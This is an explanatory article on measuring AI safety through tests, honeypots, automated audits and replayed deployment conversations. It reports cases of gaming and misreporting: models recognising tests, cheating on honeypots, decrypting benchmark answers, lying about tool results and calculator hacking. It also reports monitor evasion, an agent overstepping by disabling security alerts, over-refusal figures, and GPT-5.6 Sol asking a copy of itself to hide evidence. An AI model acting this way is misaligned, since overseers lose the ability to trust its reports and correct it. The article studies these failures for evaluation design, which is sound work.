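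A model on guard against hidden instructions may mistake a genuine warning in a file for a trick and ignore it, which would explain the lower figure. The model would then be trying to pass the test but failing because it had misunderstood its purpose.

The size of the effect makes an ordinary score from such a test hard to interpret. If GPT-6.1 Sol guessed the right purpose in half of its runs, suspected prompt injection in the other half, and behaved in each case as it did when told the same thing, it would score 55%. If a clearer scenario let it guess correctly in 90% of runs, the same model would score about 85%.

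Misreadings of this kind can also do harm in real use. SEIKOURI describes an OpenAI agent that disabled security alerts during internal work because it thought an instruction not to send Slack messages also applied to the alerts. Some of the misunderstandings that cause test failures will recur in real use, so Hsu and Arnesen's result doesn't justify ignoring those failures.

Other studies also suggest that what a model thinks a test is for matters more than whether it knows it is being tested. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) warns that a programming agent may put finishing the task ahead of safety if it thinks its performance is being tested, and may refuse work it could do safely if it thinks its safety is being tested. In *SayDo*, the three open-weight models were unsafe less often in episodes where they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, was unsafe in 24% of the episodes where it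 suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. But in one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the right answer, then guessed that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

The comparison for DeepSeek doesn't show that suspicion made the model safer. An obvious hazard may make a model more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse, even if neither reaction causes the other.

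*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds at least two variants of spoken awareness with opposite links to behaviour, and warns that attempts to suppress awareness don't affect them equally. Suppressing only one variant can make a test result less accurate. Suppose a model fails 10% of trials when it suspects nothing, none when it suspects a safety test, and 20% when it suspects a test of ability. If it suspects nothing in 60 trials and each kind of test in 20, it fails 10 of the 100, the same number as it would with no awareness. If the tester then suppresses only the suspicion of safety tests, those 20 trials also fail at 10%. The total rises to 12, further from the true figure of 10, although the model is aware in half as many trials.

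Awareness of being tested can also distort capability tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and decrypted the answers to some items, which raised its score. A sandbagging model would instead lower its score, undermining the rule-out argument, which depends on testers having seen the model's best performance.

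### Honeypots

A honeypot is a test that gives a model a chance to misbehave seemingly unnoticed. OpenAI built one for GPT-6 Astra by taking some of the hardest problems in a hacking test and planting a second answer in the software around them. Google DeepMind has also worked on realistic honeypots for scheming. Honeypots depend on realism more than most tests, because a model that recognises the bait can leave it alone.

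peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried adding one sentence to the start of a honeypot's instructions, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the extra line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, falling from 57% to 53%. The older model cheated more, but its score on this honeypot was a better guide to how it would behave without the warning.

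Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's honeypots, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. However, it also cheated when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task that contained exploitable flaws but had not been built as a trap. From this and other runs, peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, but cheats less when a test is recognisable as a trap. The two models also tied on Gray Swan's tracker, which is consistent with that conclusion.

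The experiment took only a couple of days and tested the extra line in a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The result seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that telling a model about an evaluation changes little. But the extra line also said that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is a strong hint not to cheat, so both results fit the idea that models respond to the apparent purpose of a test.

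Making a honeypot more realistic is hard because the scenario has to fit what the model believes, and those beliefs change with each release. Hobbhahn describes a scenario that referred to a model's successor as part of the o4 series. The model was convinced that its successor had to be GPT-5, and it did not believe the scenario until the testers rewrote it. Models can also be wrong about the date, in which case an accurate date may look like a mistake by the tester. According to SEIKOURI, OpenAI said on 3 December 2026 that each new generation of its models recognises or suspects tests more often. A scenario that fooled the last model may therefore not fool the next one, and a better score may show only that the new model recognised the test.

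### How much a near-perfect score is worth

If a model knows that it is in a test, a sceptic can say that its near-perfect score is close to worthless, because any model that wants to pass will behave well. How far this is true depends on how many trials awareness affected. Let *q* be the share of trials in which the model is aware, *a* its failure rate in those trials, and *u* its failure rate in the rest. Then

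measured failure rate = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *u*

In the worst case, the model never fails when it is aware that it is being tested. Then *a* is 0, and *u* is the measured failure rate divided by (1 − *q*). The table applies this to a score of 99.9%. Its last column applies the rule of three to 1,000 trials without a failure, counting only the trials in which the model was unaware.

| Share of trials with awareness | Highest unaware failure rate behind a score of 99.9% | Upper bound after 1,000 clean trials |
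|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 43% | 0.18% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 1% | 3% |
| 99% | 10% | 30% |

If a model is aware that it is being tested in 43% of trials, the score loses less than half of its value, even if all of those trials are disregarded. At 99%, a developer can learn very little from it. The argument that such scores are worthless therefore depends on awareness being almost universal. The rate at which models mention being tested can't establish this, because a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Hobbhahn asks how far anyone can trust the other 80% of trials if a model mentions a test in 20% of them. The calculation also assumes that the unaware trials resemble real use, but they may be the scenarios with the least temptation to misbehave.

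Passing a test shows that a model can identify what its developers want and do it, even if it is fully aware of the test. Ignorance of the rule is therefore an unlikely cause of failures in use. In some tests, though, suspicion helps the model pass, and it won't have that help in use. A chatbot that suspects a test of suicide risk may search a vague message for a hint that it would otherwise have missed. Its score then shows that it can respond properly to a person in danger, but not that it would notice the danger if it didn't suspect a test.

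A developer wants evaluation invariance, cheema's term for a model behaving the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic asks for this in its published principles for Claude, while leaving the model free to say that it suspects a test. An invariant model's score would be informative whether or not the model recognised the test.

Saturation makes invariance harder to check. Adding a line about a test, as peralice did, can reveal a difference only if the model misbehaves often enough without it. A model that scores 99.9% can barely improve, so the line will seem to have no effect even if the model was already treating every trial as a test. The tester instead has to reduce the model's awareness of being tested, by suppressing it or by making the scenario more realistic, and see whether failures increase. By the formula for comparing two failure rates, detecting a rise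 from 0.1% to 0.5% takes about 2,900 trials in each condition.

METR argues that if later models show far fewer faults than GPT-5.6 Sol, that could be a reason for more concern. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported this, because the same monitoring would probably have caught something worse. If the faults become much rarer, developers may have removed them, or the models may have learned to evade detection. METR takes the second possibility seriously partly because the incidents at OpenAI included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR thinks the usual pre-release evaluation can't rule out such evasion, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

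## Replacing saturated tests and keeping results comparable

If a model scores 99.9% on a safety test, the developer's next model will probably score about the same. If the developer switches to a harder test and the next model scores 70%, that score doesn't show whether it is safer than the last model, which never took the new test. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, ran into this problem when they tried to condense 22 model and system cards for comparison at a glance. Scores on several familiar benchmarks had clustered near the top, and the harder replacements interrupted comparisons between releases.

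A developer that replaces a saturated test can still compare its old and new models by running the old one on the new test. This works if the developer still has the old model and the new test is fair to both, but the usual way of finding harder prompts makes the test unfair.

### Harder prompts

OpenAI has replaced its tests of everyday conduct more than once. One of its older system cards describes a "Standard Refusal Evaluation", on which then-recent models did very well, and a more difficult set that OpenAI wrote to measure further progress. By GPT-5, models were close to perfect on the standard set, and OpenAI said it was no longer useful for detecting small changes. The company planned to stop publishing those results and instead report "Production Benchmarks", a set of conversations representing difficult cases from real use.

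OpenAI now reports these results under the heading "Evaluations with Challenging Prompts". The GPT-6 Astra card and two October documents, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), all use this heading, so the replacement has stayed in use across several generations of models.

The main score in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking is "not_unsafe", the share of replies that don't violate the company's policies. A model could raise this score by refusing more often. The older evaluation also checked for needless refusals, with requests such as translating a question about bombs into Spanish. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for applicants to a $5 million grant programme, asks testers to count both harmful replies and needless refusals as failures. A harder test that counts only one of these failures leaves more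 room for scores to improve, but it measures less of the model's behaviour.

Prompts can also be hard because they are faulty. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, warns that a task a leading model fails in every one of many trials is usually broken. It recommends writing a reference solution that passes the grader, and using only tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

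That second rule is hard to follow in a behaviour test, because the requests that models still get wrong are often the ones people disagree about. Suppose experts split 80 to 20 on how to answer 30% of the prompts, and the answer key for each of those prompts comes from one expert chosen at random. A model that always gives the majority's answer will score 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 94%. The new test will saturate at 94%, and the developer may spend months trying to fix answers that most experts consider correct.

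### How choosing past failures flatters the next model

OpenAI built a test from cases that existing models handled badly. This is an efficient way to find hard prompts, but it biases the comparison with the next model.

Suppose an old model has a 50% chance of failing on each of 1,000 prompts. The developer runs each prompt once and keeps the 500 or so that produced a failure. On those prompts, the old model's recorded failure rate is 100%. A new model with the same 50% chance of failing on each prompt will fail on about 250 of them, so the failure rate seems to have halved even though the new model is no safer. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The developer kept only the prompts on which the old model happened to fail, and the new model will pass about half of those by chance.

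The illusion is larger when most candidate prompts are easy. In the next example, the developer starts with a pool of 10,000 prompts and again keeps the ones the old model failed once.

| Type of prompt | Chance of failure | Prompts in the pool | Prompts kept | Expected failures on a second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 9,000 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Medium | 20% | 900 | 180 | 36 |
| Hard | 90% | 100 | 90 | 81 |
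| All | 3.6% | 10,000 | 360 | 118 |

An equally safe model would fail on only 33% of the kept prompts, which would look like an improvement of two thirds. Keeping only prompts that the old model failed three times out of three would raise the new model's failure rate to 84%, much closer to the old model's 100%, but would leave only about 80 prompts.

Rerunning the old model on the kept prompts removes the part of the bias that comes from luck, because that model would then also fail on about 33% of them. OpenAI appears to do something like this. In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, the company says the comparison figures come from the latest versions of earlier models, so they may differ slightly from those published at launch.

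A rerun doesn't remove all of the bias, though. Suppose two models each fail on 100 of the 10,000 prompts every time, with only 20 prompts in common. They are equally safe. But if the developer builds the test from the old model's failures, the old model will fail all 100 prompts on every rerun and the new one will fail only 20, because the test leaves out the other 80 prompts that the new model fails.

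The remedy is to draw fresh prompts from the same source, without looking at either model's replies, and run both models on them. Most of these prompts will be easy, so the test has to be large. A developer can make it smaller by choosing prompts for features that don't depend on the models' results, such as a conversation of more than 50 messages or a user who mentions self-harm. The old set of failures is still useful for checking whether particular problems are fixed in the new model.

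The bias matters most for the first model a developer tests after building the set. If OpenAI chose its prompts from the failures of GPT-5-era models and then left the set unchanged, a comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would be fair in this respect, because neither model's failures shaped the test. The bias returns each time OpenAI adds recent failures to the set.

### Private and refreshed questions

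A test can also lose its value if its questions end up in the training data. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by the AAIMES Network, an international group of government testing bodies, recommends keeping part of every test set private. Testers can then use the private part as a control. If a model scores 99% on 800 public questions and 93% on 200 private ones from the same random split, the six-point gap is too large to be luck, and the public score probably reflects memorised answers.

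The network adds that a small private reserve isn't enough. A developer can use the public questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training, so testers have to withhold a large proportion of the set. The network also suggests that impartial third parties hold the private questions. This protection lasts only while the questions stay secret, and testing a model through its developer's servers sends them to the developer.

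Keeping a test private doesn't make its questions harder, so it will still saturate if they are too easy. Testers can avoid this by writing a new batch of questions for every model release, but the batches may differ in difficulty. If the new model is two points better and the new batch is two points harder, the score won't change. Conversations drawn from real use have the same problem, because people change what they ask as models improve. Testers need to measure the difficulty of a batch separately from the ability of the models tested on it.

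### Scenarios written by another model

Testers can also have one model write and run the test for another. Anthropic uses models called auditing agents to stress-test other models in long, hostile conversations. In October 2025, it released Petri, an open-source tool for such audits.

1. A person writes a short instruction, such as "find out whether the model will hide an accounting error from its employer's auditors".
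2. The auditor model builds a scenario around it. It invents the company, plays the user, and makes up the results when the model being tested tries to open a file or send an email.
3. The auditor adapts to the replies. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach.
4. A judge model reads the whole transcript and scores it on traits such as deception.

The second version of Petri, released in January 2026, added a filter that steers the auditor away from unrealistic moves, because models had often recognised the audits as tests.

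An audit is harder to saturate than a fixed list of prompts, since a stronger auditor can find failures that a weaker one missed. But changing the auditor means the new results can't be compared directly with the old ones. Suppose last year's auditor got the old model to misbehave in 4% of conversations, and this year's stronger auditor gets the new model to misbehave in 6%. The new model could still be better, because this year's auditor might have got the old model to misbehave in 8%. A fair comparison requires the same auditor, judge and instructions for both models, so a developer who changes any of them has to audit the old model again with the new tools.

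Average judge scores can hide rare but severe failures. On a scale from 1 (no sign of the trait) to 10, a model that scores 1 in 98 conversations and 10 in two averages 1.18. So does a model that scores 1 in 82 conversations and 2 in 18, but the first model did something terrible twice, while the second was slightly evasive 18 times. The share of transcripts above a fixed cutoff distinguishes them. Anthropic reports its internal readings of test awareness this way, though cheema complains that confusing wording and incomplete results still leave it unclear how common awareness was in the Claude Mythos 5.2 audits.

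Petri scores can support a claim that one model misbehaves less than another under the same pressure, and the transcripts show what the misbehaviour looks like. The scores can't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the auditor probes for misbehaviour in every conversation.

### How much each question contributes

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, separates the difficulty of a question from the ability of whoever answers it. The most common version gives the probability that a model passes a question as

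*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's position on the scale, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the pass rate rises near *b*. A model whose *θ* equals *b* passes half the time. For a question with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, a model at *θ* = 2 passes 88% of the time and one at *θ* = 3 passes 98%.

The theory also shows how much a question helps to locate a model on the scale. The amount of information is

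*I* = *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*)

A question gives the most information about a model when the model passes it half the time. *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of passing, is then 0.25. When the model passes 99% of the time, *P*(1 − *P*) is 0.0099, about one twenty-fifth as much. A saturated test of 1,000 such questions therefore measures the model about as precisely as 40 questions that it passes half the time, if all the questions have the same discrimination. At a pass rate of 99.9%, 1,000 questions are equivalent to about four.

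Information in this formula is about a model's position on the scale, not the harm its failures could do. A request that nearly every model refuses adds almost nothing to a ranking, but if the request is for help making a nerve agent, even one model answering it is a serious problem.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied this method to eight safety benchmarks and 192 chat models. They also used adaptive testing, in which a program picks each question based on the model's earlier answers. On three of the benchmarks, about ten questions chosen this way estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) takes a similar approach with six safety benchmarks.

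Adaptive tests save a lot of money but don't create headroom, because they only select from existing questions. Using fewer questions also reduces precision. Fixed 25-question tests estimated scores with typical errors of 0.04 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is accurate enough to spot a weak model during training but far too imprecise to distinguish 99.0% from 99.9%. With 50 questions, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

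Choosing the best questions can mislead in the same way as choosing past failures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 AdvBench questions with the highest discrimination in one half, and checked them in the other. On average, the questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. They kept 68% when the statistical model was fitted with a correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values.

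### Linking an old test to a new one

If two tests share some questions, item response theory can put their results on one scale even when no model has taken both tests in full. Exam boards use this method to compare students from different years.

Suppose an old model took only the old test and a new model took only the new one, but both tests include the same 100 linking questions. The old model passed 95 of them and the new model passed 98. We can compare the models using log-odds, the natural logarithm of passes divided by failures. If every question has a discrimination of 1, the difference in the models' log-odds is the difference in their *θ*.

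- The old model's log-odds on the linking questions are ln(95/5) = 2.94, and the new model's are ln(98/2) = 3.89, so the new model is 0.95 higher on the scale.
- The new model passes 60% of the harder questions, which gives log-odds of 0.41. The old model's should be 0.95 lower, at −0.54, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 37%.

The developer can now estimate that the pass rate on the harder questions rose from 37% to 60%, although the old model was never tested on them. But the estimate depends on five failures by one model and two by the other. Because such small counts vary by chance, the 95% interval for the old model's pass rate runs from roughly 10% to 75%, so the new model might be worse.

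Linking only works well with questions that both models still fail fairly often. A developer should therefore introduce the new test before the old one saturates, and run both for a while. Once the old model scores 99%, linking works badly, and it is better to run the old model directly on the new questions.

That requires the old model to be unchanged. Companies update models after launch, and OpenAI uses the latest versions, so its comparison figures may not describe the model it originally released. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a way to check by sending 500 selected questions to 16 online services and comparing the replies with ones they had collected earlier. The method correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. A tester who kept such a set of replies from launch day could notice if an old model had changed.

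Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link tests through shared models instead of shared questions. Their formula has the same shape as the one for a single question, but applies to a whole benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. The team had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They dropped models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because a model helps compare benchmarks only if it has been tested on several of them.

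The formula fixes only relative positions, so the team set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its *α* to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts that they will score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, which makes them look fairly close. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and an *α* of 3, the same two models would score about 1% and 26%. The leading models improved steadily by about 0.55 units a year on the common scale, even though most of the individual tests saturated along the way.

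The scale is least certain for new benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet. Ho and colleagues think their method makes these benchmarks look harder than they are. The method also gives extra weight to anything that several benchmarks measure, so splitting one benchmark into two halves would double its influence without adding any data.

### Whether safety fits on one scale

A common scale for safety would let developers retire old tests without losing the long-run trend, but it would be useful only if safety behaves like a single quantity. Ability behaves enough like a single quantity for a common scale to be useful. The formula that represents ability as a single number explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

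Safety is harder to reduce to a single underlying factor. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed models' results on the eight safety benchmarks, one factor fitted poorly and accounted for 47% of the variation, while three factors accounted for 77%. They call the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A model's score on the first was practically unrelated to its score on the second.

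The clearest problem for a single scale is over-refusal. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). A scale built mainly from refusal tests would therefore show steady progress as models became more cautious.

The three factors match the way the benchmarks grade replies, so some of the grouping could come from the graders rather than from three kinds of safety. The four benchmarks in the refusal group use language models as graders, the two in the contextual-harm group look for fixed phrases, and the two in the truthfulness group use other automatic scorers. Regrading every reply with one method would show how much the graders affect the grouping. The researchers say that their factor names are only summaries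 and that the data aren't enough to tell whether there are two factors or three.

A sudden rise on any of these scales also does not necessarily mean that a model has become safer. When the team told models that they were in an evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, the models' estimated position on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69, enough to lift the pass rate on a question with a discrimination of 1 from 80% to about 96%. Comparing each model's position with its earlier one caught 84% of these cases. This comparison is useful for checking a model that is supposed to be unchanged, but it cannot distinguish this effect from a real improvement in a new model.

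Developers can still link results over time if they use a separate scale for each property and score refusals of harmful requests separately from refusals of harmless ones. Each scale would need its own set of questions or models shared by the old and new tests. There would still be gaps because some properties, such as honesty about failed work, have only a few tests.

### Reporting a comparison

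Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which gives recommendations on designing, running and reporting tests, states that when developers call a model safer than its predecessor, they mean it scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. The article defines a safety evaluation as a test of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, which excludes tests of specific capabilities. Under this definition, a model could be "safer" than its predecessor while also being much better at building weapons. Developers should therefore name the tests behind a claim that a model is safer, and report changes in dangerous capabilities alongside it.

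The AAIMES Network wants almost every evaluation to include confidence intervals. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that gets 87 may be no better. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives outside evaluators more detailed guidance, including how to draw out a model's full ability.

The network is too strict in treating overlapping intervals as a sign that there may be no real difference. With 1,000 questions and scores of 83% and 87%, the intervals run from 80.7% to 85.3% and from 84.9% to 89.1%. They overlap slightly, yet the four-point gap is about two and a half times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Developers should publish an interval for the difference between the scores.

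Near the ceiling, a chart of failure rates on a logarithmic scale is easier to read than a chart of scores. If three successive models score 99%, 99.9% and 99.99%, an ordinary chart shows one small step and one that is almost invisible. On a logarithmic chart of failure rates, the two steps are equal because each model fails a tenth as often as the one before. However, the first step prevents nine failures in every thousand trials, while the second prevents fewer than one. A logarithmic scale can't show zero, so a model with no failures in 1,000 trials should appear as an upper bound of 0.3%.

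Comparisons between companies are even harder. Campsie and colleagues found that companies often test different things, and that even when two report the same benchmark, they may give their models different tools or amounts of time to reason. An outside tester can avoid this problem by running every model under the same conditions, as Gray Swan does for cheating.

### When to retire a test

Engineers already use tests that models nearly always pass to check for regressions. Anthropic's guide for engineers distinguishes tests of what a system can newly do, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which check that it can still do everything it used to and should stay near 100%. Once a test of new abilities is saturated, it can "graduate" to being a regression test.

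Suppose a developer keeps an old refusal test of 1,000 prompts, on which its models fail about once per run. If it investigates whenever a new model fails five or more prompts, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once in 270 runs. The test will catch a rise in the failure rate to 1% in 97% of runs, but it will miss a rise to 0.3% in about four runs out of five. An old test can therefore detect large regressions, such as a training mistake that weakens a model's refusals, but will usually miss small ones.

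Outsiders can use a saturated test to check whether a model has become worse only if the developer keeps publishing the results. When OpenAI announced that it would stop publishing results for its standard set, readers lost very little information about progress, but they did lose a simple way to see whether a later model had become worse on ordinary requests. Reporting the results in one line of a system card would preserve that check.

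A developer that can retire a test whenever it likes can also drop one because the results are embarrassing. Stating the retirement rule in advance removes most of the temptation to do so. Under a reasonable rule, the developer would stop using a test as evidence of progress once it no longer distinguishes two successive models and a check shows that the remaining failures are mostly grading errors or disputed answers. The developer would then publish both the old and the new test for at least two releases, with the previous model's results on each, and keep the old one as a regression test. If scores have merely stagnated and the failures are real, the developer should keep the test and work on the failures.

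### Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but this doesn't establish that the two models are equally safe. According to Mowshowitz's account of the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened and responded by adjusting what both models refuse.

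Summarising these results as "safer" or "less safe" requires deciding how much each one matters. Failing to mention an obstacle may only waste a few hours of an engineer's time. The ability to evade monitors does no damage by itself, but it makes every other kind of misbehaviour harder to catch, so it deserves more weight than its place in a list of findings suggests.

To support a claim that two models are equally safe, a developer has to say in advance how large a rise in the failure rate it would tolerate, then run enough trials to rule out anything larger. Finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough. Suppose the old model fails three times in 200 trials and the new one fails five times in 200. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the change in failure rate runs from a fall of 1.7 percentage points to a rise of 3.7, and a rise of that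 size would more than triple the failure rate.

The set of tests had changed as well. The OpenAI card for GPT-6.2 has a page on a test called Blocker Deception, a name that doesn't appear among the deception tests in the September card for GPT-6 Astra. The October update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna includes that test and a mental health benchmark that is also missing from the September card. Unless these are old tests under new names, readers can't measure the change by comparing the two cards and have to rely on OpenAI having run the older model again. OpenAI also changed the models after it saw the regression in the jailbreak results, so the adjusted models need to be tested on the attacks that exposed the problem and on some new ones to show how much of the lost resistance came back.

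## Estimating failures from replayed and real use

Comparing two models on chosen prompts can show which fails less on those prompts, but not how often either will fail once people use it. To estimate that, a developer can replay real conversations through a new model before release, then check the model's behaviour after release.

### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does the first part.

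1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the old model's reply.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies, with another model's help, for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour, and count how often it occurs. That share is the forecast.
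5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

Suppose a user once asked ChatGPT to look up the prices of three hotels. The candidate model receives the conversation up to that request and writes its own reply, which a grader checks for invented search results. If 200 in 100,000 such replies misstate what a tool returned, OpenAI forecasts the same rate in real use.

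The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviours, from hateful content to falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample excluded business customers, programmers using the Codex agent, conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats, and everyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI use their data. People who deliberately misuse the models may be more likely to use Temporary Chats or opt out, so the measured rates of deliberate misuse could be too low.

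### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 between the forecast and real rates. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One uses the previous model's rate of misbehavior as the forecast for the new model. The other converts each score on OpenAI's tests with challenging prompts into a rate, using the scores and real rates of earlier models. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

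| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Estimate from challenging prompts | Simulation forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | None | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | None | 1.7 | 35.2 |

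The extremism and non-violent crime rows show how a saturated test can mislead. No model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 failed any of the challenging prompts about extremism, so the test could not detect that the failure rate in use rose about fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On non-violent crime, the failure rate on the challenging prompts fell from 7.7% to zero, while the rate in use barely changed. Anyone relying on the test would have thought the problem was solved, and the estimate derived from the test was about 16 times too low.

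Simulation did best at forecasting the rate of lying about tools. This behaviour became three times as common, and simulation forecast the new rate to within 5%. The challenging prompts didn't cover it.

Over three model changes, simulation correctly predicted whether a type of forbidden content would become more or less common in 20 of 27 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 16. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation was right in 12 and the challenging prompts in 7. But the team made its forecasts without having seen the outcomes only in the last round, for GPT-5.4, and the two methods tied in that round at seven out of nine. For the four largest changes in that round, simulation was right on all four and the challenging prompts on two.

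A forecast of no change was harder to beat. Simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score on the measure the team had chosen in advance was no better. It won 8 of the 11 comparisons where the rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and 3 of the 9 where it had changed less. This split slightly favours simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group. Still, developers most need warning of large changes, which a forecast of no change can never give.

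The forecasts were also less independent of the release than "pre-registered" suggests. The team filed its first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and filed a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first set did not significantly beat either of the simpler methods. The second clearly beat the challenging prompts, but the team then found a mistake in the calculation. After the correction, the second set was ahead in six of the nine categories instead of eight, and the researchers say that nobody should treat this result as confirmation of their hypothesis.

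### Reading one forecast

The simulation forecast 25.1 hateful replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, or 25,100 in 100 million replies. Dividing and multiplying by the median error of 1.5 gives a range from about 16,700 to 37,700. The real rate was 39.0 per 100,000, or 39,000 replies, just outside the range.

A range built from a median error should miss half the time, but a release decision needs an upper limit that is rarely exceeded. The 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 give a rough guide for setting that limit. Fifteen were within a factor of two of the real rate, and 19 were within a factor of 3.6. Multiplying the forecast for hate by 3.6 gives a limit of about 90 per 100,000. The twentieth forecast was off by a factor of 21, and an underestimate of that size for hate would put the real rate at more than 500 per 100,000.

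All nine forecasts that missed by more than a factor of 1.5 were too low. This pattern may not recur, since the forecasts covered so few behaviours from one model, but a developer using the method should allow for more error above the forecast than below it.

### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. This became three times as common in GPT-5.4, although the simulation had predicted that it would become much rarer.

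To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. The users and the model were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors. OpenAI had generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, and the team says it has since fixed this. With a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

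Calculator hacking is also the best example of the method finding a new kind of misbehaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team found that an automated search of simulated replies would have revealed it before release. But the researchers ran this search after they knew what had gone wrong, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the search found no new kind of misbehaviour in real use. The team takes this as evidence that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming the search catches anything that appears at least ten times.

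### Whether models recognise a replay

A replayed conversation contains a real person's request and none of the invented companies or planted files that reveal a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and 99% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests. It seems to have relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

GPT-5.2 also reasoned about oversight or grading, without being prompted to, far less often in real and simulated replies (0.12% and 0.08%) than in tests for scheming (62%). Simulation therefore avoids much of the distortion that arises when a model guesses a test's purpose. Hsu and Arnesen found that this distortion could drastically change an agent's success rate.

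In these measurements, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations that contain an older model's replies. A new model that is good at recognizing its own style might detect the change of author, and these figures don't show how often that would happen.

### Agents and simulated tools

Replaying a chat requires only the text. Replaying an agent's session is harder because the agent also reads files, runs programs and sends requests, and the files may have changed since the original session. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the damage that the simulation is meant to forecast.

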